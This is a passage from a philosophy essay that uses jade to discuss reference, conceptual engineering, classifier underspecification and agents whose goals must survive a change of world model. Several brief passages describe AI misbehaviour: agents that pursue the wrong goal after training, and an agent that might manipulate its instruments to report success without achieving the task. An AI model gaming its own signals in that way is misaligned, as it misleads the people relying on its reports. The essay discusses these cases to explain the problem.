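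Jade is a real case, though not in China, where buyers knew that the stone from Burma was different. In Europe, the name passed from American jadeite to Chinese nephrite after people had forgotten the first stone. A collector in 1750 might have read in Monardes about an American stone that people wore against pains in the side, and known that it was called jade. Since she also knew that her Chinese bowl was jade, she might have concluded that it was made of the same mineral. She would have been wrong, and she could not have discovered this by thinking about the word. A difference in density might have alerted her, but only if she had both stones to weigh.

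The change took generations, so it is more like "Madagascar" than Peter's move. It is a change of reference only if "jade" was at first limited to jadeite. If the word always covered any stone with the right look and toughness, only the samples changed.

Goldberg asks what Peter would say if he learned of the move. For jade, we know how people responded, because Europeans kept the word for both minerals after Damour's analysis. This favours the blend over replacement. On the blend view, the word had widened from one mineral to two while its users thought they were still talking about one. LaPorte would object that a decision people made after 1863 is poor evidence of what the collector meant in 1750.

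## How should a concept be redrawn on purpose?

Nobody decided that "jade" should pass from one mineral to another, and the collectors who used the word in 1750 didn't notice that it had. But people can also change a concept deliberately. In *On Explication*, Rudolf Carnap (1950) described one method, explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place for some purpose. LaPorte thinks scientists have often made such choices without announcing them.

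### Carnap's four requirements

Explication has two steps. The first is to say which use of the word needs replacing. An inexact concept has no exact definition, so one does this by giving examples and setting other uses aside, as a biologist would set aside the fish of the zodiac. The second is to state rules for the new concept in the vocabulary of the theory that will use it. Carnap judged the result by four requirements:

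- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one in the cases that matter, though it may differ considerably.
- Exactness: the new concept has explicit rules and is less vague than the old one.
- Fruitfulness: it allows many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity: its definition, and the laws that mention it, are as simple as the other requirements permit.

All four are matters of degree, and Carnap thought simplicity the least important.

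One of Carnap's examples is "fish". Biologists replaced the everyday concept with one he calls *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded animal with a backbone that lives in water. Ordinary speakers counted whales as clear cases of fish, but whales are not *piscis*. Carnap accepted this loss of similarity to the everyday concept because the new one supports more generalisations. A forum post, *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, explains why a biologist would want to make the same change for dolphins. Dolphins resemble fish in features that suit an animal for swimming, but their ancestry explains why the many features they share with other mammals occur together. A fishmonger does not need the new concept, and Carnap did not expect him to give up the old one.

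His other example is warmth. "Warm" sorts things into classes and "warmer" ranks them, but temperature gives each thing a number. These numbers let us state laws that we couldn't state with "warm". For instance, heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by about a tenth.

Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that Carnap's own examples don't quite meet his requirements. *Piscis* draws a more useful boundary than "fish" but may be just as vague, so Brun asks only that a new concept be no vaguer than the old one. He also judges similarity by whether the new concept can serve the old one's purpose, which has to be specified first, rather than by whether their extensions overlap.

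### Three ways to redraw "jade"

Suppose three people want a stricter concept of jade. A mineralogist wants to predict a stone's density and composition. A carver wants to know how the stone will behave under her tools. A customs officer has to collect a duty on imported jade and defend his decisions when importers appeal. They consider three candidates: nephrite only, nephrite or jadeite, and any tough stone that takes a polish.

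"Nephrite or jadeite" is the closest to current English use, since "Nephrite only" leaves out the most expensive jade and the broad candidate lets in agate. The broad candidate is also the least exact, because someone has to decide how tough a stone must be to count. "Nephrite only" is the simplest. The three people could agree about all this and still rank the candidates differently, because they want to use the concept for different purposes.

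| User | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineralogist | Nephrite only | Nephrite or jadeite | Any tough stone |
| Carver | Any tough stone | Nephrite or jadeite | Nephrite only |
| Customs officer | Nephrite or jadeite | Nephrite only | Any tough stone |

The mineralogist prefers "nephrite only" because nephrite and jadeite differ in density and composition. The carver does best with the broad candidate because it covers every stone she could work in the same way, including some she has never seen. But the broad candidate makes toughness part of the definition, so she has to test a stone for toughness before she can call it jade, and she no longer learns anything from "jade is tough."

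The customs officer needs a rule that a laboratory can apply and that dealers can't easily avoid. Under "nephrite only", a very expensive jadeite bangle would enter duty-free. Under the broad candidate, he would have to argue about whether each polished stone was tough enough to count as jade. His ranking of the candidates depends on the law's purpose. If the law banned jadeite from one country instead of taxing jade, he would need a rule that distinguishes jadeite from nephrite.

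Carnap's idea of fruitfulness has to be broadened to cover all three users, since he had general statements in mind and the officer wants a workable rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes explication in law as well as in science, but Brun reserves the word for theoretical purposes and thinks that other kinds of redrawing need their own standards. The difference matters because, as Queloz (2022) argues in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, people who are not already trying to build a theory have no reason to adopt a concept just because it is more precise. The mineralogist therefore can't tell the carver to stop calling jadeite "jade" just because her definition is more precise. She would have to show that it helps with carving. In *Needs of the Mind* (2026), Queloz develops this approach by treating the need for a new concept as a mismatch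 between the concepts people have and the situation they are in.

The mineralogist would do better still to stop using "jade" in her work and use "nephrite" and "jadeite" as two separate concepts. Carnap's method allows several replacements for one concept to exist side by side, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, and Carnap himself divided the concept of evidence confirming a hypothesis. In one sense, evidence E confirms hypothesis H if H is likely given E, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold. In the other, E confirms H if it makes H more likely than before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose a dealer is 95 per cent sure that a bangle is jadeite, and a slightly low density reading reduces this to 90 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the reading confirms the hypothesis in the first sense but not in the second. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible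 principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these principles concern the first sense and some the second, so combining them was a mistake.

### Does the new concept change the subject?

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a puzzling concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the puzzle. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

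Pinder (2017), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, argues that philosophers usually make Strawson's objection to explication sound cruder than it is. He illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to think only one of them is wrong. It seems to follow that the plate is neither, which is hard to believe. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle never arises, because a thermometer can show that one of them has misjudged it. But we still don't know which step of the original argument was wrong, or why it seemed right.

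Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous, so a more precise language exposes the confusion. This answers Hempel's puzzle well, because separating two senses of "confirms" also explains why the principles looked compatible. It answers the puzzle about the plate less well, unless someone also shows how "warm" misled us. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) similarly argues that the old problem may remain unsolved even if the new concept keeps the subject the same.

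Brun thinks the objection is sound when the old concept is itself what we want to understand. In other cases, he thinks it shows only that a particular replacement isn't similar enough to the old concept for the purpose at hand. Botanists define "berry" so that bananas and aubergines are berries but strawberries are not. Using their definition to classify fruits doesn't change the subject, but using it to follow a recipe would.

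### What has to stay the same?

Philosophers now discuss such changes as "conceptual engineering", and they disagree about what must stay the same for a revised concept to keep its old subject. Sally Haslanger, who has proposed new definitions of race and gender, begins by asking what purpose we want a concept to serve. On this approach, a definition that serves the purpose better can improve the concept even if it changes the extension. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) also distinguishes two ways of improving a concept on an externalist view. People can better understand what their word already picks out, or they can change what it picks out. Better understanding cannot change the subject. If "water" was always true of H2O alone, the chemists who discovered its composition improved our understanding of the same stuff.

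Prinzing (2018), in *The Revisionist's Rubric*, argues that a concept survives any change that preserves its function, even if its extension changes. This works well when a concept has one function, but "marriage" has legal, religious and romantic functions, which can conflict. Prinzing concludes that people who use the word in these different ways may have different concepts. By the same reasoning, the carver and the customs officer may have had different concepts of jade before either of them redrew theirs. This is awkward, because they could have agreed that the same bangle was jade. Huang (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that a concept's function is itself a theoretical notion, and looks instead for continuity with ordinary users' commitments.

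Herman Cappelen sets a looser requirement in his 2018 book *Fixing Language*. He argues that two people can be talking about the same topic, and even say the same thing, although their words differ somewhat in extension. If a dealer in 1850 and a gemmologist today both say that jade is tough, we can report that they agree without checking whether they count exactly the same stones as jade.

Delia Belleri objected in 2025 that such judgements are unstable. She compares the United Nations' definition of torture, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted for purposes such as obtaining information, with a US Department of Justice definition that required pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to a major bodily function. If a prisoner suffers organ failure, he counts as tortured under both definitions, and reports using them seem to agree. But if he suffers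 terribly without such damage, he counts as tortured only under the UN definition, and the difference that Cappelen would let us ignore is the one that matters. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, similarly thinks that Cappelen can answer Strawson's objection if it rests on ordinary judgements about who is saying the same thing, but not if it is understood in another way.

McPherson and Plunkett (2024) hold that sameness of topic depends on context, which seems right for jade. Suppose a woman asks a dealer who groups nephrite with jadeite whether her grandmother's bangle is jade. The dealer's answer addresses her question if she wants to know whether the bangle is likely to survive a fall, but not if she wants to know whether it is the mineral named on her grandmother's insurance papers, even though neither of them has changed what "jade" means.

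### Can anyone control what a word refers to?

Externalism raises a separate difficulty. Fischer (2020) explains in *Conceptual control* that if a word's past use or its users' surroundings determine its meaning, and people can't change these, it seems they can't give the word a new meaning by deciding to. A mineralogist who wants "jade" to mean only nephrite can't change which stones the Spanish saw in Mexico in the sixteenth century.

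Cappelen accepts that we have little control over meaning but thinks that trying to improve concepts can still be worthwhile. Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, replies that improving concepts does depend on being able to change meanings, but that people have enough control to do this under causal theories of reference. He calls this control "collective long-range control", since a group can exercise it over time even though no single speaker can do so at will.

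On Devitt's theory, later groundings help to fix a word's reference, so people can change the reference by changing what they apply the word to. If every museum, dealer and laboratory used "jade" only for nephrite for the next fifty years, the word would probably come to refer to nephrite alone. The reference of "Madagascar" shifted from the mainland to the island in the same way, though nobody intended it. Koch's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that externalism makes deliberate change impossible, but a lone reformer would have little chance of making such a change.

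Someone in a hurry can introduce a new word instead, because a new word has no old samples to outweigh. When Damour named *jadéite* in 1863, he did not have to persuade anyone to stop using the word for something else. It is harder to get other people to adopt a new word or change how they use an old one. *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) argues that the comparison with engineering is misleading here, because nobody designs concepts from outside. People maintain concepts by teaching them, disputing them and correcting one another, and a reformer is one more participant. This fits the campaign for "fei cui" well, since its supporters include a laboratory and a trade association that have to persuade buyers and competitors.

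### The vote on "planet"

Astronomers deliberately redrew the concept of a planet. They had no accepted definition when they discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, so they could not say whether it was the tenth planet. On 16 August 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) published a draft definition based mainly on roundness, which would have given the solar system twelve planets. Eight days later, its members adopted a different definition, under which a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet", leaving eight planets.

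The members already knew the relevant features of these bodies and were choosing where to draw a boundary among them. Nobody had learned anything new about Pluto during those eight days that could explain the difference between the two definitions. The members also rejected a proposal to call the eight planets "classical planets", which would have allowed dwarf planets to count as another sort of planet. Accepting it would have been closer to what Europeans did when they kept "jade" for both minerals.

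According to *Pluto Demoted*, a report on Space.com, only the 424 astronomers who had stayed until the last day of the Prague meeting voted. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, complained that they were less than 5 per cent of the world's astronomers and called the definition technically bad. Mike Brown supported it, although it meant that Eris, which he had discovered, was not a planet. The AAS Division for Planetary Sciences reports that critics also objected to late changes in the text and to its use of orbital dynamics. Supporters thought the definition workable and considered eight planets a sensible number, given what astronomers had found beyond Neptune. The division thinks the IAU could probably have been more open but doubts that this would have changed the result.

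Carnap's requirements help explain why the astronomers disagreed. The definition is fairly similar to earlier use, since it keeps eight of the nine familiar planets. It is more exact than what it replaced, though the IAU still needed a separate procedure for borderline dwarf planets, and critics found the condition about clearing a neighbourhood unclear. Its fruitfulness depends on the user, so someone who studies how orbits develop has good reason to separate bodies that dominate their region from bodies that don't. A geologist may learn more by grouping Pluto with Mars, because both are massive enough to be round and have surfaces shaped by their own histories. An astronomer who studies other stars gets little help from a definition that mentions the Sun, and the committee behind the draft admitted it had not dealt fully with planets elsewhere.

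The IAU's resolutions are not binding, so the vote could not by itself change what everyone meant by "planet". Stern could go on calling Pluto a planet without misunderstanding the resolution. If a teacher told her class in 2000 that there were nine planets, the vote did not show that she had been wrong, because a later decision is poor evidence of what she meant.

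## Do trained classifiers sort by surface features or by hidden causes?

Suppose a dealer wants a program that can tell jade from other stones. He gives it measurements of a thousand stones, each labelled "jade" or "not jade". All the stones he labelled "jade" are nephrite, and the rest are marble, ordinary green glass and serpentine. The program looks for a rule that reproduces his labels. One rule calls a stone jade if its density is between 2.85 and 3.1 g/cm³, which includes nephrite and excludes the other three materials because they are less dense. A second rule calls a stone jade if it is very tough and takes a good lustre. Both rules reproduce every label. The dealer then brings in a jadeite bangle with a density of 3.3 g/cm³. The first rule rejects it but the second accepts it, and nothing in the thousand labels shows which answer he wanted.

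Computer scientists call such a program a classifier and the labelled stones its training set. Neither rule mentions microstructure, but both depend on it. The density rule depends on how the two minerals differ, and the toughness rule depends on the interlocking crystals they share. The program is in much the same position as the carvers who named a heap of nephrite pebbles, except that someone could have asked the carvers what they cared about.

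### Many rules that fit the same labels

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on data like the training set but differ on other data. Holding back some of the stones for a final test doesn't help the dealer, because every piece of jade he holds back is nephrite too.

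In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks classified pictures by texture, whereas people used shape. In 2020, Geirhos and others used the term "shortcut learning" for relying on rules that work on the usual tests but fail when conditions change. For example, a network that has seen cows only in fields may fail to recognise one on a beach. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past it to the end.

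### Shape and texture

Geirhos's 2019 test used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Researchers count how often a network names the shape and how often it names the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), ResNet-50, a standard image network, typically classifies images by texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials.

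In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question what this shows, because the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture an advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28 per cent. People kept 76 per cent, and two networks with more modern training kept 62 and 65 per cent.

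These figures show that the older network depended heavily on local shape, and that better training reduced this dependence. They are weaker evidence that the older network did not need texture, because by the researchers' measure, the smoothing removed only about half of it. The researchers also chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, so the results may not hold for harder images.

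The shape bias score can be misleading. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that a network that labels 8 per cent of images by shape and 2 per cent by texture has the same shape bias as one that labels 80 per cent by shape and 20 per cent by texture. They found that many of the mixed images were hard for people to recognise too. When all the networks' usual labels were allowed, the networks labelled only 4 per cent of the images by shape on average and 21 per cent by texture. With clearer images that showed either a shape or a texture, the averages rose to 46 and 63 per cent.

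*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still relied mainly on texture when it conflicted with shape, and that language guidance during training made them rely more on shape. But its test also combines one object's shape with another's texture, so some of Kim's objections may apply to it.

Shape and texture are both surface properties, so a network that relies on shape is no closer to detecting hidden structure than one that relies on texture. It would do worse at identifying jade, since carvers make dragons and bangles out of many materials. The surface properties a network relies on also depend on its training. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

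### Can current models see past appearances?

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, have some ability to recognise a material when its appearance changes. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) tests them on objects of the same material under different lighting and with different shapes, and finds that, like people, they use the surroundings to recognise a material in difficult conditions. This goes beyond matching colours and textures, because the same material can look dull in one scene and glossy in another. It would not help with Putnam's liquids, because training on photographs cannot teach a model to separate two materials that look the same in every photograph.

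Models do badly when an object breaks the usual pattern. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses pictures of things that rarely occur together. On questions about what kind of object a picture showed, LLaVA-NeXT-8B was right 19 per cent of the time, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 32 per cent and one commercial model 43 per cent. The paper attributes these results to the models' reliance on what normally goes together. Such a model might label any green bangle in a jeweller's window "jade". However, the two open models are small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

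Text can state what a thing is made of, which a photograph often can't show. In *You are what you're for* (2023), Zhang, She and colleagues gave the language models GPT-3 and BLOOM stories about scientists who try to turn one thing into another, such as a chicken into a worm. Each story described what the result looked like, what it was made of and what it did, for example whether it produced eggs or helped to decompose organic matter. The model had to say which of the two things the result was. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more one factor affected GPT-3's answers than another.

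| Kind of thing | Purpose over composition | Composition over appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts, such as beds | 74 | 14 |
| Living kinds, such as chickens | 59 | 14 |
| Non-living natural kinds, such as soil | 7 | 43 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that what a thing is for matters most, then what it is made of, then how it looks. For non-living natural kinds, the group most like water and jade, purpose had only a slight advantage over composition, and both counted for far more than appearance. That result is closer to Putnam's view than the overall ranking is, but the group had only four members (lightning, clouds, the sun and soil). BLOOM's answers were weaker and more mixed, and in the non-living group composition mattered no more than appearance. The "purposes" are also questionable because GPT-3 supplied them itself. A chicken produces eggs because of its inner nature, so a story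 about eggs may be partly evidence about that nature, even when the story also describes the chicken's insides.

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) records language models' answers about a raccoon that doctors have altered to look and smell like a skunk. One answer says that it is still a raccoon because its genetic makeup has not changed. Another says that it is both a raccoon and a skunk, much like the people who said that XYZ was water in one sense and not in another. The raccoon comes from a well-known psychological experiment, so the models' training text may have included discussions of it. These models are also several generations old. The stories state the hidden facts, so they test how a model weighs such facts, not whether it would look for them.

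### Keeping several classifiers

The dealer can avoid choosing a rule too early by keeping both and running them on his unlabelled stones. An expert's label helps him choose between the rules only when they disagree about a stone, and then one label is enough to eliminate one of them. If the expert says the jadeite bangle is jade, for example, he can reject the density rule. Sebastian Seung and colleagues described a method of this kind in 1992 as "query by committee". In the game with the coin, a single level with the coin halfway along would likewise distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that runs to the end.

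In favourable cases, choosing which stones to ask about greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose the remaining rules differ only in the highest density they accept, and 1,000 unlabelled stones lie in the disputed range. The dealer asks the expert about the stone in the middle, discards the rules that get it wrong, and repeats. Each answer halves the range, so ten labels are enough (2¹⁰ is 1,024). This assumes the expert makes no mistakes and one of the rules is right. The reduction can be much smaller when the rules combine many features.

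Neural networks raise another difficulty, because a dozen networks trained in the same way may all rely on the same shortcut, so their predictions never differ. In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed DivDis, a method that trains several classifiers to fit the labels while making their predictions differ on unlabelled examples. The method then uses a few extra labels to choose which classifier to keep. They reported that it found more reliable features in image and language tasks where the training data did not settle which features to use. But the unlabelled examples have to include the disputed cases, just as a dealer needs jadeite in his shop before anything prompts him to ask about it.

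There must also be a settled answer for the expert to give. The mineralogist and the carver want different concepts of jade and could label the same bangle differently, so whoever picks the expert also picks the concept the program will follow. If LaPorte is right, the expert may even be deciding for the first time what counts as "jade".

### Does a language model's "water" refer to H2O?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a language model's word "water" may refer even if the model was trained only on text and has never come into contact with water. They say the opposite conclusion relies on a picture of reference that Kripke and Putnam refuted. In their variant of Kripke's Peano example, a student called Luke repeats the only sentence he has read about Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with proving arithmetic incomplete. Luke still says something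 about Peano, though it is false, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing, since they have no such link to him. The texts a model learns from also have a history, which in the case of "water" leads back to H2O.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends mainly on whether the model belongs to the speech community. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Children have this intention without being able to describe it, but whether a language model can have it remains open. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer.

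In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), Chalmers extends Twin Earth to two identical thinkers who have no senses and communicate only in text. One refers to H2O and the other to XYZ, because their communities do. He sees no obvious reason why the same could not be true of language models, if they can refer at all.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag argues that a word's history alone can't settle what it refers to. History explains why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, which played no part in the word's use on Earth, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen, since every sample of water that people named also contained oxygen. Appealing to chemists doesn't solve the problem because, as Weisberg pointed out, their use of the word varies too. Ostertag adds that Kripke's chain depends on each speaker's intention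 to keep the word's reference, and he doubts that language models have such intentions.

The objection about oxygen is the qua problem again, and it applies to people as much as to models. History can't fully explain how the human word first came to refer to a substance and not to one of its elements. But once people had settled that, a model might inherit the result, as later speakers do on Devitt and Sterelny's theory. So the oxygen example doesn't show that a model's word fails to refer. Ostertag's point about intentions is more serious because it concerns the inheritance itself. He accepts that if models have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring.

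Some philosophers hold that chatbots are the only language models whose words refer, because people have given them feedback in conversation. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that if this feedback left a model unchanged, its words would refer while those of an identical model without feedback would not. He finds this absurd, but an externalist need not, since Putnam's twins can match internally and still refer to different liquids. Søgaard thinks reference can depend both on a model's internal representations and on its links to human speakers.

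In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) question an assumption behind all these arguments, that if a model's "water" means anything, it means something we could say. The facts that fix what human words mean depend on contingent human habits, such as deferring to experts, and different facts might fix what a machine's output means. They suggest, for example, that the way an archive selected and stored web pages might help to determine what GPT-3 means. They accept that not just any fact can fix meaning. Someone who says that a pet rock means that it is snowing because of its quartz crystals has to explain why crystals should give the rock any meaning at all.

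Their suggestion is easier to accept for a classifier that finds its own categories than for a chatbot that uses English words in familiar ways. Suppose the dealer's program groups stones by a pattern that matches no mineral and no property he can name. He could introduce a word for "whatever the program picks out", but Cappelen and Dever point out that such a word gives him no more than quoting the program would. He would know that two bangles had received the same label without knowing what else they had in common.

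## What should an agent do when something it values splits or merges?

A dealer whose program mislabels a bangle can correct the label, but an agent whose goal is to acquire jade has to decide what to buy. Suppose a museum tells its agent, a person or a machine, to acquire as much jade as it can. The only jade the agent has handled is nephrite, and its model of the world contains a single material called jade. After it learns some mineralogy, its new model contains nephrite, jadeite and serpentine, but no jade, so it no longer knows what its instructions require.

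Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He uses "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. A crisis occurs when an agent's goal is stated in terms of one ontology and the agent adopts another, in which the goal may not be well defined. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so an agent that adopts quantum physics has to work out what its goal now means.

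An agent could avoid such crises if its goal concerned only its own sensory inputs, since these stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world. An input signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent might learn to manipulate it. The museum's agent, for example, might make its instruments report jade without putting any in the display cases.

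### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposes a procedure for models with a finite number of hidden states. In such a model, the current state and the agent's action determine how probable each next state is, and the state determines how probable each observation is. The agent then does the following:

1. It constructs a map, φ, that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one.
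2. It constructs a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse.
3. It adjusts both maps until each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.
4. It gives each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

To check the maps, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of observation probabilities. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise:

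Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are identical. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, so the table sizes are incompatible, but the intended version is clear from his explanation.

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program found several solutions that small adjustments could not improve. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end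 therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which is what most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new middle square would have got a utility of about a half.

### Why matching predictions does not settle jade

Suppose three collectors have bought only nephrite and think all jade is alike. If they knew the mineralogy, one would want only nephrite, another would want jadeite too, and the third would want any stone that looked, felt and carved the same, including serpentine. For now, they share a model of the world and assign the same utilities to its states. When they learn the same new model, de Blanc's procedure must give them all the same translation, because it uses only the two models and the old utilities. Whatever utilities it assigns to jadeite and serpentine will be wrong for at least two of them.

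Their past purchases don't help either, because every stone they ever bought fits all three candidate extensions: "nephrite only", "nephrite or jadeite" and "anything jade-like". Computer scientists call this problem underspecification in classifiers. It also limits what an observer could learn by watching the collectors. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A collector who turns down a jadeite bangle may want only nephrite, or she may want jadeite too but think this bangle is glass.

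A more formal account of translation has the same gap. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation, which in effect makes each feature in one ontology a weighted sum of features in another. For the collectors, this might be:

amount of jade = amount of nephrite + w × amount of jadeite

They have never bought jadeite, so the equation fits all their purchases whether w is 0, 1 or anything in between. The definition requires a translation to hold in every possible case, including purchases of jadeite. But nobody can apply the definition to those purchases without already knowing how much jade they contain.

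### Choosing before the answer is known

An agent that doesn't know which extension is right can still assign each one a probability. Suppose the museum's agent assigns 0.5 to "nephrite only", 0.3 to "nephrite or jadeite" and 0.2 to "anything jade-like". It can afford one of three lots, and it values every kilogram of jade equally. The table shows how many kilograms of jade each lot contains under each reading of the agent's instructions.

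| Lot | Nephrite only (0.5) | Nephrite or jadeite (0.3) | Anything jade-like (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kg of nephrite | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 kg of jadeite | 0 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| 200 kg of serpentine | 0 | 0 | 200 | 40 |

If the agent has to choose now, it should buy the nephrite. If it could first find out which reading is right, it would buy nephrite, jadeite or serpentine accordingly, for an expected value of 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 200 = 97 kilograms of jade. Finding out is therefore worth up to 37 kilograms to it.

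A single yes-or-no question may provide most of this benefit. If the agent asks only whether serpentine counts, it buys serpentine if the answer is yes and nephrite if it is no, for an expected value of 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 60 = 88. If it asks only whether jadeite counts, its expected value is 75. Serpentine is less likely to count than jadeite, but asking about it adds more expected value (28 rather than 15) because the serpentine lot is so large.

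The size of the lot also causes a problem. If the dealer offers 400 kilograms of serpentine, its expected value rises to 80 and the agent buys it instead of the nephrite, even though it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that serpentine isn't jade. The agent would do the same for any amount over 300 kilograms. A dealer with a cheap and plentiful imitation could always make the sale by adding more of it.

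### Is a kilogram worth the same on every reading?

The calculation assumes that a kilogram of jade matters equally whichever reading is right, which utility theory does not guarantee. Levine states a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that preferences meeting four consistency conditions determine a utility function except for its zero point and its unit. An agent certain of the "anything jade-like" reading would therefore make the same choices if we doubled all its utilities. But if an agent is unsure which reading is right, doubling the utilities for that reading alone would raise the expected value of 200 kilograms of serpentine from 40 to 80, and the agent would buy it.

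Nephrite is a natural common unit, because it counts as jade on all three readings and the agent has always valued it. This works if the agent values a kilogram of nephrite equally on each reading. The agent might not, since jade is rarer if only nephrite counts, and the museum may want jade partly because it is rare.

Another approach is to give the best lot a score of 1 on every reading. Nephrite then has an expected score of 0.76, jadeite 0.39 and serpentine 0.2. If the dealer offers 400 kilograms of serpentine, nephrite still scores much higher than serpentine, 0.73 to 0.2. But this approach makes the value of a kilogram depend on what else is for sale, which is hard to justify.

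The agent may also have been wrong to value every kilogram equally. A museum with a few display cases gets less from its hundredth kilogram of jade than from its first. If the value of a lot rises with the square root of its weight, the dealer would need to offer more than 1,500 kilograms of serpentine, rather than 300, for the agent to prefer it to the nephrite. Valuing jade this way makes the agent harder to exploit without changing its beliefs about what jade is.

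The readings are hardest to compare when they appeal to different reasons. If nephrite matters because of tradition and jade-like stones matter because of their beauty, there may be no fact about how much beauty is worth a given amount of tradition. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that utility functions run into trouble whenever an agent has several independent objectives that it can't reduce to one another. An agent that is uncertain about a single objective faces the same kind of problem if it averages over readings of that objective.

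### Two kinds that turn out to be one

Merging two kinds can change how much an agent values their members. Suppose the warden of a nature reserve protects two kinds of finch, 16 pairs of brown and 9 of grey. She thinks the first few pairs of each kind matter most, so she values each population at the square root of its number of pairs. Her total is √16 + √9 = 7. A geneticist then shows that the finches are one species in two colours. If she now counts them as one population, her total falls to √25 = 5.

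The total falls from 7 to 5 because the finches are counted differently, not because any have died. What matters is how each total would affect her choices. Suppose another reserve offers her 26 brown pairs in exchange for all her finches. The 26 pairs would have a value of √26, or about 5.1, so she should refuse if the two colours count separately and accept if they count together. If she had valued every pair equally, her total would have been 25 either way and the discovery would not have affected this choice.

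Whether she should count the birds together depends on why she valued the first few pairs most. If she wanted to prevent extinctions, she should count them together, because there was only ever one species to save. If she wanted visitors to see both colours, the geneticist's finding is irrelevant and she should count them separately. People likewise treat ruby and sapphire as different gems, although both are corundum.

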